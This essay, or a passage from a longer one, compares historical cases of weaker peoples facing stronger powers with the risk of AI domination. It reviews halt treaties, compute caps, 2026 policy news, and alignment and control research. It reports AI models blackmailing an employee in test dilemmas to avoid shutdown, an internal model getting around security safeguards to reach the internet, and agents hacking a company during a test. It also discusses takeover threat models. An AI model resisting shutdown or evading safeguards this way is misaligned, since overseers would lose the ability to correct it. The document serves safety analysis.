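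Siam, now Thailand, survived without matching the European powers militarily. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, brought the provinces under central control and hired advisers from several rival countries so that none had too much influence. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to land east of the Mekong. It later ceded more territory to France and Britain. The historian Thongchai Winichakul argues that Siam was itself competing for these borderlands, so some of what it lost had never clearly belonged to it. The central kingdom kept its independence, largely because Britain in Burma and France in Indochina wanted a neutral country between them, and in 1896 they agreed to leave the central river valley alone.

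Modernisation failed to protect Punjab. Its ruler, Ranjit Singh, agreed on a border with the British in 1809. From the 1820s he employed veterans of Napoleon's armies to train his troops, and his foundries cast modern cannon. When he died in 1839, his army was probably the best in India outside British control. But several of his successors were murdered within a few years, and committees of soldiers began to dictate terms to the court. War with the British broke out in 1845. The Punjabi army came close to winning one of the early battles, though its commanders may have been in secret contact with the enemy. Britain annexed Punjab in 1849. Punjab's weapons were closer to Britain's than Siam's were, but after 1839 nobody in Punjab had firm control of the army.

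### Stronger servants: the Mamluks

Rulers of medieval Egypt deliberately created a force stronger than themselves. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan in 1240, distrusted his relatives and his free-born commanders. He bought many Turkic boys from north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and then freed them. These soldiers, called Mamluks, had no family in Egypt and owed everything to the sultan, so he expected them to be loyal, and as far as anyone can tell they were.

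Al-Salih died in November 1249 while a French crusade was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders. Al-Salih's son Turanshah, the new sultan, gave important posts to his own followers and threatened his father's Mamluks. In May 1250 they killed him and took power, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The historian David Ayalon emphasised that a Mamluk was loyal to the particular master who had bought and freed him and to the comrades he had trained with, and that this loyalty didn't pass to the master's son.

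This is the closest precedent for machine domination, because the weaker party chose the members of the stronger one, trained them from childhood and armed them. The stronger party resembles a machine that obeys its first owners and then treats their successors as obstacles.

Most armies could overpower the civilians who pay them, yet many have never tried. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes the problem as making a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask but obedient enough to do only what they authorise. Britain had a military government in the 1650s and has not had one since. From 1689 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to keep an army in peacetime, and Parliament long renewed the law on military discipline for only about a year at a time. The army's legal basis would therefore lapse unless civilians extended it, which is safer than letting the army keep its powers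 until somebody dares to remove them.

India and Pakistan divided the same colonial army between them in 1947. Pakistan had its first successful coup in 1958, and India has never had one. In *Army and Nation* (2015), the political scientist Steven Wilkinson attributes this difference partly to precautions by Indian governments, which lowered the status of the top commander, balanced regional groups among the senior officers and built up separate paramilitary forces. India also had a stronger ruling party, so the precautions may not fully explain the difference.

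Lasting civilian control of the military is still not universal. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. Where civilian control has lasted, it has helped that soldiers have civilian families and disagree with one another, and that a coup can fail because some units refuse to join. These facts may not apply to machines. Copies of one AI system might all join a coup, for the same reason that guards with a shared flaw might all defect.

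### Counting the less famous cases

People remember dramatic defeats, so a list of them makes precautions look less effective than they are. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined all the very unequal wars he could find between 1800 and 2003. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's score because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept only wars in which the halved score was still at least five times the weaker side's. In the Vietnam War, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops, so the ratio after halving is about 50 to 1.

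Of the 200 wars, the weaker side won 28.5 per cent. Its record improved steadily.

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

In an earlier article of the same name, Arreguín-Toft (2001) explained that he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so these figures overstate how often the weaker side won outright. The method is still reasonable for judging precautions, since a weaker party that avoids defeat has usually got what it wanted. His measure of strength also leaves out technology, so it would make Cortés's few hundred men the weaker side against the Aztec empire.

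The sample includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. It therefore leaves out the removal of the Cherokees, the overthrow in Hawaii and Perry's visit to Japan, where the weaker side gave way with little or no fighting. It also leaves out peoples whose defences deterred a stronger neighbour from attacking. The first omission makes the weaker side's record look too good and the second makes it look too bad, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

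Even at the best odds in the table, those of the late twentieth century, a people that had to fight three wars would have only a 13 per cent chance of losing none of them, if each result were independent. In practice, a victory may discourage the next attacker, as Adwa did for a generation.

Arreguín-Toft's explanation for these victories is less encouraging for humans than the victories themselves. He distinguishes direct strategies, which aim to destroy the enemy's forces, from indirect ones, which aim to break its will. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger won 76 per cent of the time. When they used different kinds, as when guerrillas avoided battle with a regular army, the weaker won 63 per cent of the time. Wars in which the strategies differed lasted longer on average (4.9 years against 2.7), and the public or the ruling elite of the stronger country often lost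 patience.

Guerrillas also depend on the enemy's restraint, because they have to leave their farms and families within its reach. In 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa disagreed about whether to surrender to the British, and they fought on partly because they trusted British civility. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. In the Caucasus, Russia overcame a long guerrilla resistance by 1859 after cutting down much of Chechnya's forest and bringing up heavy artillery. A machine that didn't tire of war or care about civilians would remove both things guerrillas rely on.

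### How often states disappear

Fazal counted state deaths, defining a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states suffered a violent death at some point. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so each had about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year and a 60 per cent chance of surviving for a century.

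Violent state death became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported and the United Nations Charter codified. If she is right, the norm is a large-scale example of a precaution that lowered a hazard rate for decades. But she also lists other changes that made conquest less attractive, including nuclear weapons and the growth of trade. She stresses that a norm lasts only if somebody punishes violations. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal 2025), written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, describes the norm as crumbling.

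Her definition misses some cases that count as domination. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendly government and left the border unchanged. Her list also leaves out peoples whom other states did not recognise, such as the Cherokees. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, includes any state-like body that controls a populated territory, which greatly increases the number of state deaths. The increase is partly due to his definition. Gleditsch points out in a review that Lemke counts some cases in which rebels replaced a government, which other scholars would call regime change.

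Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) also casts doubt on the norm. He finds that in the developing world only unrecognised states became safer after 1945, although the norm is supposed to protect recognised ones. The safety that Fazal observed may therefore have depended heavily on what happened among richer countries.

Fazal found that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of revival. Poland disappeared in 1795 and returned in 1918. A conquered state can return only if its people are still there, so the possibility of revival is a reason for hope under rule or guardianship but not after displacement.

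### What made the measures hold

No single condition was enough in these cases, but because the cases differ in several ways at once, we can't tell exactly how much each condition matters.

| Measure | How long it held | Who had to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese isolation | 1639 to 1853 | Japan |
| Cherokee treaties | 1785 to 1838 | The United States, which wanted the land |
| Recognition of Hawaii | 1843 to 1893 | Foreign powers |
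| Punjab's modern army | 1820s to 1849 | Punjab, whose rulers lost control of the army |
| Ethiopia's modern weapons | 1896 to 1936 | Ethiopia |
| Siam's reforms and diplomacy | 1850s onwards | Siam, with Britain and France restraining each other |
| Parliament's control of the British army | 1689 onwards | Parliament, through money and law |

Whether these measures worked depended most on whether they could be enforced. The Cherokees had a written promise and a favourable judgment from the highest court, but could not enforce either. Liliuokalani had the sympathy of an American president, but he would not act on it. Parliament, by contrast, could stop paying the army. A measure is safer if the weaker party can carry it out alone, or if the stronger party loses something valuable by breaking it.

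Rivalry among the strong saved Siam and helped Menelik to buy guns, but relying on it is dangerous. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) argued that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are particularly likely to die, because each rival may take the buffer for fear that the other will take it first. Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland between them in this way from 1772 to 1795. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (Lemke, 2025) also finds that buffer states die more often, and that they lose more wars. Siam escaped because its neighbours preferred a neutral country between them to a shared border and were able to agree to keep it neutral. Competing AI systems might likewise leave humans in control of something that neither wanted the other to have, or they might race to seize it.

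A small gap in power helps a weaker people survive, though it did not save Punjab. Lemke finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its chance of survival, perhaps because stronger states also get into more dangerous conflicts. But he compares human states, and his result may not hold for a much wider gap in power.

Time to adapt helps the weaker side only if it uses that time and can learn faster than the stronger side advances. Suppose the weaker side is fifty years behind and each year masters three years' worth of the other's progress, while the stronger side moves ahead by one. The gap shrinks by two years annually and closes after twenty-five. If the stronger side speeds up to four years' worth of progress a year, the gap grows even though the weaker side is learning as fast as before. Meiji Japan learned fast enough to catch up, while Ethiopia fell further behind despite having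 forty years to adapt after Adwa.

Unity also mattered. The United States got its treaty with the Cherokees with only a few hundred signatures, and Punjab's leaders were killing one another when they needed to prepare for war. In Ethiopia, by contrast, Menelik's rivals marched with him to Adwa.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

In some ways, humans are in a worse position than the colonised peoples were. Japanese officers could learn everything that European officers knew, because they had the same kind of brain. Humans may be unable to match capable machines whatever they do, and would then have to rely on other machines and face the sultan's problem again. Strikes and boycotts could hurt colonial rulers, who needed their subjects' work, but would not hurt machines able to maintain themselves. Ethiopia regained its independence with British help, but humanity as a whole has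 no outside power to help it.

Other differences favour humans. As Carlsmith pointed out, humans can control much of how they build machines. The Cherokees had no influence over how Georgians grew up or what they wanted, and Japan could not decide how many warships the United States would build. Humans can also study a machine's internal workings, which no sultan could do with a Mamluk. For the moment, humans also own the data centres and power stations. Finally, humans can begin to prepare earlier than colonised peoples, who usually began when the stronger party already existed and was beyond their control.

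Neither the defeats in history nor the successes of Siam and the British Parliament can therefore establish whether precautions against machines will work. Al-Salih's mistake is the one humans could most easily repeat, because he made it while he was still the stronger party and could have bought fewer Mamluks, or none.

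## Not building such machines

Relinquishment means deciding not to build machines able to dominate people, or to stop building them. This is the human equivalent of buying no Mamluks. It is the only precaution that people take before such machines exist, so nobody has to outwit or bargain with a more capable opponent. However, other people may build the machines anyway.

### The case for stopping

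Butler called for the destruction of every machine, but Joy only wanted scientists to limit work on intelligent robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules). He accepted that this meant giving up some kinds of knowledge. He wrote that a bomb blows up only once, but a robot that copies itself can become many. He also considered a defence proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy objected that the shield might attack what it was supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes do.

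Joy thought these technologies would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because they would need no rare materials or large facilities. He has so far been too pessimistic about AI. Developers train the most capable systems on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Developers don't choose a system's goals directly, they say, so a superintelligence might have the wrong ones, and people would not get a second chance to correct them. If they are right, no country would gain anything by building one first.

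That much certainty is hard to justify, but the case for a halt doesn't depend on it. Four of the institute's researchers argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop, since governments already take strict measures against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

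### Why rivals might build anyway

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and argued that no ban could prevent it. He wrote that every advance in automation brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government were terrified of the result.

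In a 1998 note, Good also blamed competition between countries and wrote that he thought "we are lemmings". Gray agreed in 2023, after thousands of people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause. Gray saw no chance that they would, and no leading company did. Musk started a new AI company the same year.

Whether competition defeats a ban depends on how dangerous the competitors think the machines are. Suppose a government scores winning control of a superintelligence at 100, neither it nor its rival building one at 60, the rival winning at 20, and ruin for everyone at 0. If both build one, they are equally likely to win. The table shows the government's average score.

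| Chance that building ends in ruin | Government's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 60 | 18 |
| 10% | Build | 90 | 54 |
| 50% | Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| 50% | Build | 50 | 30 |

At a 10 per cent risk of ruin, building is better whatever the rival does, as Vinge expected. At 50 per cent, holding back is better as long as the rival does too. The threshold is 40 per cent with these scores, but it is much lower if the government considers extinction far worse than losing a race. If ruin scores −1,000, for example, building alone averages −10 even at a 10 per cent risk.

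Vinge's argument is therefore weakest where he was most confident, when every government is terrified. Governments that were frightened enough would want to stop together. But in every row, a government that expects its rival to build does better by building too, so fear is not enough to stop them unless each can check what the other is doing.

### What a lasting halt requires

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), uses principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues have since written a much more detailed draft.

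The first requirement is agreement among everyone able to build the machines. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Like Tokugawa Japan, a country that stopped alone would be safe only until outsiders overtook it. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition and bring in other countries by offering them security and access to AI, or by threatening sanctions.

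The members then need a limit they can measure, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

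Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would also need physical access to the chips they found, to check whether the owners were running old models or training new ones.

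Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries could then disrupt a forbidden project by unspecified "other means", which might include sabotage or military force. But a country that left the treaty could act quickly because it would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI.

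The last requirement is included because better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. The next table shows how the limit would be affected if this continued, assuming that each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half an H100's rated speed.

| Years after the treaty | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run at the start | Time needed on 16 unmonitored chips |
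|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 35 minutes |

After a little over four years, a training run that the treaty originally banned would no longer need approval. Lowering the limit each year would help for a while, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose banning research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

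This is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a new algorithm can fit on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues reply that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Joy had also hoped that scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. But a few people who kept quiet could do a lot of damage. The transformer, the 2017 design on which language models are based, reduced the computation they need by a factor of about seven, which would ordinarily have taken nearly two years of progress.

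Even an imperfect research ban would give people more time. If it slowed the annual fall in costs from threefold to 1.2-fold, costs would take 25 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of about four. But if the treaty had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only an even chance of lasting 34 years. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on which methods work. A halt would therefore prevent domination permanently only if people kept renewing it or used the time to find another precaution.

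The draft also assumes the halt begins before AI can do much of the work of improving AI. Otherwise governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. By late 2026, machines were already doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so a treaty would probably have needed some of these more intrusive controls.

### Restraint over other technologies

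People have held back from cloning humans. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. The United States has no federal ban, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby anywhere. Cloning a human may well be possible, because Chinese scientists produced two cloned monkeys in 2017. They implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get those two, and few people would accept that failure rate for human babies. A country would also gain little wealth or military power by cloning people.

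The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a harder test because it phased out chemicals that were already profitable. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, in refrigerators and spray cans. Industry developed substitutes, rich countries helped poorer ones pay for them, and members restricted trade with non-members. Every country eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

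Biological weapons are a more awkward case. Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the unilateral American decision to give them up. The United States had realised that rogue states or terrorists could easily copy weapons that had taken it an enormous effort to create. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned them internationally. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention has never had inspectors, and some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

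Scientists and governments had earlier failed to hold back from building nuclear weapons. American scientists began work on the bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first, but carried on after Germany surrendered. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch's insistence on sanctions doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Later agreements, with inspections, helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and only nine countries have them now.

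Restraint worked when a violator had little to gain, as with cloning, or when outsiders could detect violations and manufacturers had a good substitute, as with CFCs. It failed when governments thought a weapon might decide a war and could not trust their rivals to give it up. Four cases are too few to estimate the odds for AI, and neither success involved a technology of great military value. Superintelligence would probably be more tempting than any of the four. Large training runs are fairly easy to detect, like CFC emissions, but secret research on algorithms would be as hard to find as a germ laboratory.

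### Late 2026

Public calls for a halt grew during 2025 and 2026. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it was safe. In September 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, used *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) to ask governments to act without waiting for another "warning shot". There had been one that summer, when AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

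World leaders discussed the problem at the United Nations the same week. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, but that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants every country to halt work on AI that improves itself and to bar companies that break basic safety rules from its markets. The threat of losing access to markets could help enforce a halt, as the trade restrictions did for CFCs.

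In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might cover some existing systems. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass Congress.

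State laws in California, New York and Illinois have got further, but they require much less, and none stops anyone from building a more capable system. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

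AI companies have asked for limits. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month they signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. In November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed that their companies' strongest internal models were too dangerous to release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. But by early December there were still no new federal laws (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

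Companies have also held back some of their work. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The decision showed that a company could give up a release despite heavy competition, but OpenAI had already built the model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

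Delays in training are closer to relinquishment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic delayed training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a trial 14-day wait before the company uses any new frontier model to help develop better ones, and suggested that Congress require a 60- to 90-day wait.

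These seemingly short waits would matter more if machines began designing their successors very quickly. A 60-day wait allows at most six generations of models a year, however fast the machines work, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26. The waits only slow development, so a company that obeyed them would still eventually build the same machines.

*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a full pause if it was global and verifiable and included China. He put the chances of that at "very low" but thought "we should try" (*Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, International Business Times, 2026). His position matches the 50 per cent rows of the earlier table, where a competitor prefers a joint halt but won't stop alone. A company risks little by saying this while a joint halt is unlikely, so the delays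 in training are better evidence that the fear is sincere.

### What a halt would cost

The most obvious drawback of a halt is losing the good that more capable machines would have done. About 60 million people die each year. If a halt delayed by ten years a technology that would have prevented one death in ten, about 60 million more people would die. A 0.7 per cent chance of killing everyone alive has about the same expected death toll, so a halt would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, but not if it only postponed the danger. The loss would be smaller if existing models and narrow medical AI, which the draft treaty allows, could do some of the same work.

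A second objection is that a halt needs extensive surveillance. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time to avoid a distant danger.

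Milder rules have opponents too. David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories could afford audits and tests but businesses with small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. The draft treaty would avoid part of the problem Sacks describes by exempting the smallest training runs, at least until falling costs made them dangerous.

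The most serious drawback of a halt is that it gives an advantage to anyone who breaks it. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's lead in AI, and that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the inspectors and resuming work themselves. If they resumed, they would race a rival with a head start and have less time for safety. If they waited and their suspicions were correct, a government that had broken the treaty would have the first superintelligence.

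## Building machines that will not or cannot dominate

If people build machines able to dominate them, they can still take two kinds of precaution. They can give the machines aims that exclude domination, so that the machines will not take control even if they could. They can also keep the power to correct or stop the machines, so that any attempt to take control fails. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made much the same distinction between selecting a machine's motives and limiting what it can do. His limits included isolating the machine, running it on inferior hardware, and setting triggers that shut it down if it becomes dangerous.

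Giving a machine the right aims and being able to switch it off are each meant to protect people if the other fails. Suppose a machine that runs a city's water supply turns out to prioritize the pressure in the pipes over the people who drink the water. If engineers can switch it off and retrain it, the city has only a few bad days. If the machine's aims are right but the off switch breaks, it goes on supplying clean water and lets the engineers repair the switch.

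If each of the two precautions had a 10 per cent chance of failing (an invented figure), and the failures were independent, both would fail 1 per cent of the time. But a machine with the wrong aims may have a reason to resist correction, as instrumental convergence implies, so the controls are most likely to fail when people need them. How often they fail in that case depends on how capable the machine is.

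| Machine's ability compared with its overseers' | Chance that its aims are wrong | Chance that controls fail if they are | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Similar | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Much higher | 10% | 90% | 9% |

In the last row the controls achieve almost nothing, and people's safety depends on the machine's aims. The controls and the aims can also fail together even if the machine doesn't resist. An off switch is useless if nobody notices that the aims are wrong, or if a city can't manage without the machine. A company in a hurry may also neglect both.

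### Training the aims

The most detailed evidence on aims comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a company is about to shut down an AI system that has read emails revealing that the employee in charge is having an affair. Some models given this role tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause of Claude's misbehavior and tried several remedies. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so a model that had to act by itself in an unfamiliar situation relied on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction in which AIs misbehave. Consistent with this, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name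 other than Claude.

Researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
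| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. The last row is the most encouraging, because its examples were conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The training still worked when the AI had to act, and it used about a twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

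Those principles are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic acknowledges in it that Claude's behaviour may not always match this description. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training on such texts also affects what a model learns afterwards. Two models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on first.

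In December, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026). He said efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training a model on dilemmas like those in the test, generalised badly. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Training methods therefore differ in how well they carry over to new situations, and a good score on a familiar test doesn't reveal that difference. Kutasov and colleagues worked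 mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. They call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

Machines can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of a model. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This approach could make alignment research much faster, but it requires a reliable measure of each fault. No test can directly measure whether a machine would take over the world if it could, because nobody can safely give it the opportunity.

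Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. It is reasonable to hold both of his opinions if alignment methods work now but nobody can show that they will keep working.

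### A mother and her baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton argued that trying to keep machines submissive was hopeless, because they would be much cleverer than people and would find ways around any restraint. He proposed giving them something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby, because mother and baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. A baby can't overpower or outwit its mother, but its crying gets her out of bed at night. Hinton added that caring machines would not want to lose the instinct, since they would not want people to die. He admitted that he didn't know how to build this instinct into machines.

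The nearest thing to a test of this idea comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which AI characters had healthy emotional habits, such as keeping calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other texts reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were about everyday conversations. Developers therefore seem able to partly train a kind character, but declining to blackmail an employee is very different from looking after a helpless species for ever.

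Mammals evolved maternal care through kinship, which machines do not share with humans, so developers would have to produce the instinct by training and protect it from later selection, as dog breeders protect docility. The instinct could also attach to the wrong thing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's wide mouth and rapid calls trigger the warbler's instinct to feed its young. A machine might similarly care about something that resembles human happiness, such as smiling faces on a screen. And since mothers mostly care for their own babies, a machine might care only for its owners.

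Some mothers neglect or harm their children, but relatives, doctors and courts can step in. If the machines were far more capable than everyone else, nobody could step in to protect humanity.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection is justified, because a baby controls very little. It can demand milk, but its mother decides where it lives, what it eats and which vaccinations it gets. Even if Hinton's plan worked, it would produce benevolent guardianship, which is a form of domination. Babies also grow up and stop needing their mothers, whereas humans would remain less able than the machines.

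LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simpler version of an idea LeCun already had. LeCun would build machines that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails that include submission to humans and empathy. If this works, people would stay in charge. It also combines the two precautions, because obedience becomes one of the machine's aims.

### Machines that accept correction

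Microsoft took a similar approach in September 2026, when it published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

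Putting human control first is sensible, because people who keep control can correct most other mistakes. But a code only describes what developers want, and a model will follow it only if training succeeds. If a machine lets people switch it off only because it was trained to, one training failure could remove both its good values and its willingness to be switched off. That makes it less safe than a machine people could switch off even if it resisted.

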